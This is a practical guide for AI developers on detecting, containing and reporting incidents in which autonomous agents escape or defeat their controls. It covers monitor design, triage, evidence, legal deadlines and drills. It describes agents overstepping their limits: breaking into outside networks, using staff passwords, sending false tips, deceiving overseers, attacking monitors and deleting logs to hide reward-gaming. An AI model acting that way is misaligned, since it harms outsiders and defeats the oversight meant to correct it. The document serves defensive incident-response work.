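A developer needs one procedure that takes in every warning sign, names the person who decides whether a case is reportable, and records when the company learned each fact. The federal practices of October 16, 2026 cover much of this, but they do not include a severity scale, a report form or a way to handle several legal deadlines at once, so developers have to develop these themselves.

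### The ten federal practices

NIST, NSA and CISA sort the practices into five stages. Many of the practices are ordinary cybersecurity, while the new ones deal with an agent that acts on its own and may look for gaps in its controls. The table uses the agencies' headings, with details of the later practices from National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
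| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access a task needs, use test machines once, and allow connections only to listed addresses |
| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Set severity scores, run drills, open a channel for outsiders' reports and bring in outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network; plant decoys |
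| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and expect a model's output to contain attacks on the monitor |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs, and have people verify the key facts |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and cancel any passwords they used |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuild from clean copies and test every control before restarting |
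| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target |
| Report | 9. Government | File the reports the law requires, then share control incidents and near misses voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Reporting is the last stage on the list, but some of it has to happen much earlier. For example, an agent may still have access to someone else's network when the developer finds out, and the network's owner needs a warning long before the developer finishes its repairs.

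Staff should use the full definition of a control incident in the agencies' joint document, because it includes actions that affect nobody outside the company. NSA's press release (2026) describes these incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", so a team that relied on it might ignore an agent that switched off an internal monitor.

A developer could turn the ten practices into this procedure:

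1. Record the warning sign, whoever or whatever raised it.
2. Score its severity and stop the agent if the score calls for it.
3. Preserve the evidence.
4. Warn anyone affected.
5. Decide which rules require a report.
6. File the first report.
7. Send updates as the facts become clearer.
8. Find the root cause and repair it.
9. Test the repair before restarting.

Steps 2 to 5 should overlap. If a company finished collecting evidence before warning a victim, the victim would stay exposed for longer than necessary.

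### Intake and triage

Warning signs come from monitors, staff and outsiders. Outsiders often can't tell that an AI system was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't tell when it found its intruder. The developer's public reporting form should therefore ask when the event happened, which systems it affected and which network addresses were involved, so that the developer can compare the answers with its own logs. Customer support and press staff need instructions to forward any warnings they receive, since a victim may write to whichever address is easiest to find.

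An engineer should be able to open a case without first deciding that it is an incident. Closing a serious case should require the agreement of a second person from outside the team running the agent. Two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's on-call staff advised that a suspicious test could continue.

Decoys, which the agencies call canaries, can catch what other monitors miss. A developer might leave a password where no task requires an agent to go, so that any use of it raises an alarm. Outside testing has found gaps in a leading developer's internal monitoring, so a lack of alarms is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

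Triage means sorting warning signs by severity and urgency. The agencies mention two factors that affect severity: the uninstructed actions and their effect on internal or external systems. The following scale uses both. Its "reporting lead" is the person who decides whether a case is reportable.

| Level | What has happened | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A safeguard stopped a routine attempt | An agent requests a blocked website once | Count it and review the totals weekly |
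| 1 | The agent got past a safeguard or kept looking for a way around it, but another safeguard stopped it | It finds an open connection and the monitor ends the run | Investigate within a day |
| 2 | The agent crossed a limit, with effects only inside the company | It uses an engineer's password to finish a task | Stop the run; tell the reporting lead within four hours |
| 3 | The agent affected an outsider, deceived its overseers or gained access to model weights | It sends the police a false tip | Stop similar agents; tell the reporting lead within an hour |
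| 4 | Someone could die or be seriously hurt, or critical infrastructure is at risk | It disables a clinic's patient alarms | Warn those in danger and call the reporting lead and a senior executive at once |

Staff should score the worst outcome that the evidence makes plausible, and lower the score only when new evidence justifies it. If an agent has logged in to a hospital's network and nobody knows why, the case stays at level 4 until someone confirms that the agent cannot reach anything patients depend on.

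The level determines how quickly the company responds, but not whether the law requires a report. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is at least a level 3 event even where no report is due.

### How many people does it take to read the alarms?

Suppose a developer runs agents 2 million times a day and 20 of those runs involve a real event. Its monitor detects 90% of the real events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs.

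| | Runs per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 20 | 18 |
| Harmless runs | 1,999,980 | About 2,000 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | About 2,018 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, because harmless runs are so much more common than harmful ones. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them takes about 168 hours of work a day. If each reviewer can read alarms for six hours per shift, the company needs 28 reviewers on duty every day, or about 40 employees working five-day weeks.

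If the company pays for only 100 hours of review a day, the backlog grows by 68 hours daily. After 30 days, a new alarm would wait about 20 days for review. Under a reasonable-belief test, the reporting period might not start during that time, so the company could miss an attack for weeks and still meet its legal deadline.

A developer can reduce the work by making the monitor less sensitive or adding a second automatic check. The rates below are also invented.

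| | Alarms people read per day | Hours of review | Real events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 2,018 | 168 | 18 |
| Less sensitive monitor (70% detection, 0.01% false alarms) | 214 | 18 | 14 |
| Second check that clears 90% of false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of real ones | 217 | 18 | 17 |

The second check is better here because it saves as much time as the first and finds three more events. It still discards about one real event a day, along with 1,800 false alarms. Reading a random 100 of the discarded alarms would take about eight hours a day and find a real event roughly every 20 days. That is too slow to show whether the check is getting worse, so the developer should also feed it recorded incidents and count how many it passes on.

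Neither change helps with the two real events a day that never raise an alarm. The company can find those only through staff, decoys, outsiders or a later search of its logs.

Reviewers will also be too slow for some events. Participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. In this example, the developer could automatically pause every run that raises an alarm. That would interrupt only about 1 run in 1,000, which is worth it to stop an attack before anyone has read the alert.

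### Stopping the agent and preserving evidence

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports the findings of the May workshop, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. The findings are participants' judgments rather than measurements, but the agents' behavior in 2026 supports several of them.

One gap is containment. ExecutiveGov reports that isolating a single computer may not stop an agent that can use several tools and online services. The developer also has to cancel the agent's passwords and access tokens, which would otherwise keep working from another machine. Robert Saul, who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues in a NIST (2026) workshop abstract that every phase of traditional incident response needs rethinking when an attack targets a model or an autonomous agent.

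During a live incident, cutting the agent's network access is usually the best first step. It stops further harm to outsiders while preserving the machine's memory and files for investigators. The developer can then cancel the agent's credentials, pause agents with the same setup and copy the evidence. If copying would delay the shutdown while someone is in danger, the developer should shut the agent down first. The agencies also want shutdown policies to cover monitor failures and tampering, so a run should stop if its monitor stops, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

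Workshop participants also pointed out that an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions. Investigators may therefore be unable to reproduce an incident by running the agent again, and need the original records. The federal practices call for preserving, as far as the investigation requires:

- the model's weights and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training);
- the test environment and its network logs;
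- the agent's recorded reasoning and tool calls;
- actions that the system rejected.

An agent's rejected actions show what it was trying to do. A log of only successful actions might make a determined search for a way out look like one lucky accident.

People should verify the important facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, because a model from the same family might share the blind spots of the model involved. Investigators should also look for similar agents that took part in the incident or escaped the same control.

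The agencies' advice on monitoring lists the model, the surrounding software, the host and the network, but the security executive writing in TechRadar points out that it omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Monitoring these too is sound advice, though the executive works for a vendor that could benefit from it. When an agent logs in to an email service, the service makes its own record of the login, which the agent usually can't edit. Investigators can compare that record with the agent's description of what it did.

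Other companies may hold some of this evidence. According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants wanted contracts to include stronger terms on incident notices, as well as terms on audit rights and preserving evidence. Developers need such terms with cloud providers and outside evaluators. TechRadar reports that the test machines in Anthropic's summer cases had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. A contract could require both companies to confirm the network settings before each test and keep a record of the check.

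### Evidence and privacy

Full records of what agents do can contain customers' conversations, medical details and passwords. Privacy rules generally favor deleting such data once the company no longer needs it, but investigators may need it months later. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these duties before an incident.

Developers can take months to discover or confirm an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, so deleting all logs after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm a May breach involving its Gemini model, so even a 90-day log retention period would have been too short.

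One compromise is to keep different records for different periods. A list of tool calls with their times and destinations contains less personal information than a full transcript, so a developer might keep the list for a year and ordinary transcripts for 90 days. When someone opens a case, the developer stops automatic deletion of the relevant records. Investigators move them to a restricted store, work from copies without names where possible, and set a date to review whether the developer still needs the originals.

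Under this compromise, if someone discovers an event after six months, the list may show that an agent submitted a form but not what the agent wrote. Developers should therefore keep full transcripts longer for risky work, such as hacking tests, which should not involve real customers' data anyway. The EU's Code of Practice or a lawsuit can also require a company to keep incident records longer.

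### Who decides, and when did the company know?

The reporting lead should not manage the team or product involved in the incident. The lead needs a deputy for nights and holidays, access to the logs, a lawyer to consult, and authority to file without permission from the sales or communications department. If the lead decides not to file a report, the record should give the reasons and list any missing facts that could change the decision.

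Reporting clocks depend on what the company knew and when, so the case record needs separate entries for:

- when the event happened;
- when a monitor raised an alert;
- when a person first read it;
- when the company learned each important fact, and from what source;
- when those facts supported a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred;
- when the reporting lead made a decision;
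- when each notice went out.

Staff should record these times as they go, in a single time zone, and correct mistakes with a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Entries should be more precise than "Possible breach." For example, "At 14:10, Lee saw that the agent had downloaded two files from the clinic's server" records a fact and shows who knew it.

The lead should also review open cases at fixed times, such as every eight hours for levels 3 and 4, and record whether the evidence now supports a reasonable belief. Otherwise the company may have enough facts on Tuesday but not notice until Friday's meeting. An unread alert is harder to classify, because the company could say it knew nothing yet and a regulator could reply that the facts were already in its systems.

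### A deadline example

Suppose a developer maintains internal software with an agent built on one of its released frontier models. At hour 0, the agent breaks into a clinic's network without being told to. At hour 30, a reviewer reads the resulting alert. At hour 40, after checking the logs and calling the clinic, the developer has a reasonable belief about what happened.

The reporting lead first has to determine whether the event is reportable under each law, which depends on what the agent did at the clinic. In version A, it copied appointment records and nobody was hurt. In version B, it also switched off an alarm, and a patient was seriously injured. The agent did not deceive the developer in either version. The table assumes that the state laws cover the developer, that the break-in counts as a loss of control, and that the developer has signed the EU's Code.

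| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No report | Hour 400, or 390 if discovery means the first reading |
| EU Article 55, with the Code's deadlines | In force | Hour 160, if the breach is serious | Hour 160 for a serious breach; hour 400 for the injury |
| Federal securities rule | In force for public companies | Probably no report, since the systems belong to the clinic | Same |
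| New York and Illinois laws | Enacted; in force January 1, 2027 | No report | Hour 112 |
| CIRCIA | Pending a final rule | Probably the clinic's duty, if the rule covers it | Same |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Hour 112 | Hour 112 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | Hour 208, if Commerce has designated the model | Same, or sooner if the danger continues |
| Federal practices | Voluntary | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline |

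Each figure is the hour when the clock starts plus the time allowed. For example, New York's 72 hours start at hour 40 and end at hour 112, and California's 15 days are 360 hours. If the event happened in December 2026, the developer would have to report version A only to the EU, and version B to California as well. If it happened in January 2027, New York and Illinois would have the earliest ordinary deadline for version B.

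If the developer learned at hour 40 that other patients were still in danger, California would also require a notice to a suitable authority by hour 64. The developer should call to warn the clinic much sooner, because it knew at hour 30 that its agent had made an unexplained connection.

The answers for CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law, may soon change. CISA sent the final rule for White House review on October 1, and it is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. Until then, reports to CISA remain voluntary except for federal civilian agencies (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The developer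 should therefore check whether the clinic has its own duty to report and quickly give it the facts it needs.

### One process or several?

A developer could run a separate process for each law or a single process built to meet the strictest deadline. With separate processes, a team would have to classify an event before it knew which procedure to follow, and the facts needed to classify it often arrive late. In the clinic example, the developer might start with version A and learn of the injury a day later. A single process would already have preserved the evidence by then.

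Separate teams may also give different accounts of the same event. Legal 500's *The Cyber Crossfire* (2026) warns that investigators may compare what a company told regulators, customers and shareholders, and recommends a central structure for managing incidents. It adds that Congress generally does not accept common-law privilege as a limit on its access to information, so a congressional committee may still obtain the findings of an investigation directed by lawyers.

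The main argument against a single process is that it can lead a company to report too much, too early. A company that sent every authority the same report within 72 hours would tell California about events the state's law does not cover, and might lose confidentiality by doing so. It would also report earlier than it had to. In version B, California's deadline is hour 390 on the stricter reading, and the company could explain much more about the cause then than at hour 112.

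The strictest deadline is a poor standard for all reports. China gives some network operators one hour to report serious cybersecurity incidents. A developer covered by that rule needs a fast process for those reports, but would gain little from rushing every near miss in California through it. Mondaq similarly recommends separate workflows for cyber incidents and ransom payments, which will have different deadlines under CIRCIA.

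The best arrangement is a single investigation with separate filings. Everyone works from one record of the facts, and the reporting lead keeps a list of each law's trigger, deadline, recipient and required contents. The developer aims to have a first report ready 48 hours after it forms a reasonable belief, or hour 88 in the example. That is a day before the deadlines in New York and Illinois, and would also meet the 48-hour deadline that California's agencies have recommended, if legislators adopt the same trigger. The developer then files only where a rule requires it or where it has chosen to report. It can file a California report early with the others because it can amend the report later.

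If the lead worries that a regulator will count from the unread alert, the developer can aim to report by hour 72 instead. That would meet a 72-hour deadline even if the clock had started with the event, and it would still leave the developer 32 hours after forming a reasonable belief.

### A report template

CSET researchers Dixon and Frase recommend recording the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, the people and organizations affected, the technical data, and the context. The template below adds the entries developers need for legal deadlines and updates. The last column shows version B at hour 88.

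| Component | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filing details | Case number, first report or update, contact person, the law that applies | Case 27-014; first report; New York and Illinois |
| Type of incident | What happened, and why it meets the legal definition | Loss of control of a frontier model that caused bodily injury |
| Harm and severity | Actual harm, possible further harm, severity level | One patient seriously injured; alarm working again; level 4 |
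| Those affected | People and organizations, and when the developer told them | One patient and one clinic; clinic called at hour 31 |
| Technical data | Model, version, tools, permissions, failed safeguards, location of logs | Maintenance agent with network access; monitor raised an alert but did not stop the run |
| Context | Test, internal use or public use; the agent's instructions | Internal use; told to update a software library |
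| Timeline | The times in the case record | Event at hour 0; first reading at 30; reasonable belief at 40 |
| Response | Containment, repairs, advice to others | Agent stopped and its credentials canceled at hour 31 |
| Unknowns | Missing facts and when to expect them | Why the agent chose the clinic; update due in seven days |

A developer can complete the shorter state forms from this record, which covers all four items they require. A report under the EU's Code would need more detail on the evidence that the model was involved.

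According to Mascellino, CISA has added details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, to its incident form, so a report to the agency may need to include them. These categories can describe how an agent got into a server, but they are little help in explaining why an agent with an ordinary task tried to. Under the federal practices, voluntary reports to NIST and NSA should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them.

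The first report should separate facts from guesses. The statement "We found no evidence that the agent copied records" could mislead unless the report also lists the logs that investigators checked. An update should identify each change to an earlier statement, so that regulators don't have to compare versions. After the first report, weekly updates would be a sensible default for levels 3 and 4, with an immediate update if someone turns out to be hurt or a key statement proves wrong.

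### Repair and restart

A root-cause analysis has to explain why the agent broke the rules and why the safeguards failed. In the clinic case, investigators would ask why the agent could reach an outside network, why it used that access, why the monitor did not stop it and why nobody read the alert for 30 hours. Each cause may need a different fix. If the company only blocked the clinic's address, the next agent could still break into another clinic.

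Before restarting, the developer rebuilds the affected systems from copies it knows to be clean. It fixes any flaw the agent used, or reports the flaw to whoever can fix it, and checks that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work. The agencies also suggest replaying the recorded incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. The developer should vary the replay, for example by changing the address, tool and order of the agent's actions, because a monitor could pass an exact replay by matching details specific to the original incident.

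An incident during training needs particular care. Suppose an agent gets a high score by breaking into a server and then deletes the log. If the developer keeps that score, training may reinforce the break-in. If the developer penalizes only the break-ins that its monitor catches, the model may learn to hide them better. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning a method that neither reinforces the behavior nor makes it harder to detect. The developer might return to a checkpoint from before the incident, close the route to the server and test the resumed model with a monitor that played no part in its training. These steps may still fail, because the earlier checkpoint may already have the same tendency.

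A senior manager then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk the company has accepted. The developer writes an after-action report and shares the lessons with others in the supply chain, such as evaluators and cloud providers.

### Drills

A drill can reveal that a phone number is out of date or that nobody on duty can stop a training run. Slides from In-Q-Tel (2026), a US technology investor that works with intelligence agencies, describe a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Participants at a NIST workshop recommended exercises on agent failures. Mondaq suggests having outside lawyers direct such exercises, which may help keep candid criticism out of court.

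A drill for an agent incident might start on a Saturday night with a stranger's email to customer support that mentions unusual logins but not AI. Half an hour later, the organizers say that the agent's log is missing ten minutes. They later reveal that a patient has been hurt, so the reporting lead has to revise the legal analysis. The organizers should also include an event that looks alarming but is not reportable, since unnecessary reports waste officials' time.

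A discussion cannot test the equipment, so the company should also run a technical drill on a harmless job. It can simulate an escape, let the alarm sound and measure how long it takes to stop the job, cancel its credentials and retrieve the logs. OpenAI's slow shutdown in September is a good reason to time the whole sequence, not just the alarm.

The company should use the drill's results to revise its plan. If the first email takes 20 hours to reach someone who understands it, the company needs better intake. If staff identify the incident within an hour but spend two days arguing over who may file the report, the company should give the reporting lead clearer authority. It can then repeat the drill unannounced, with different staff and new facts.
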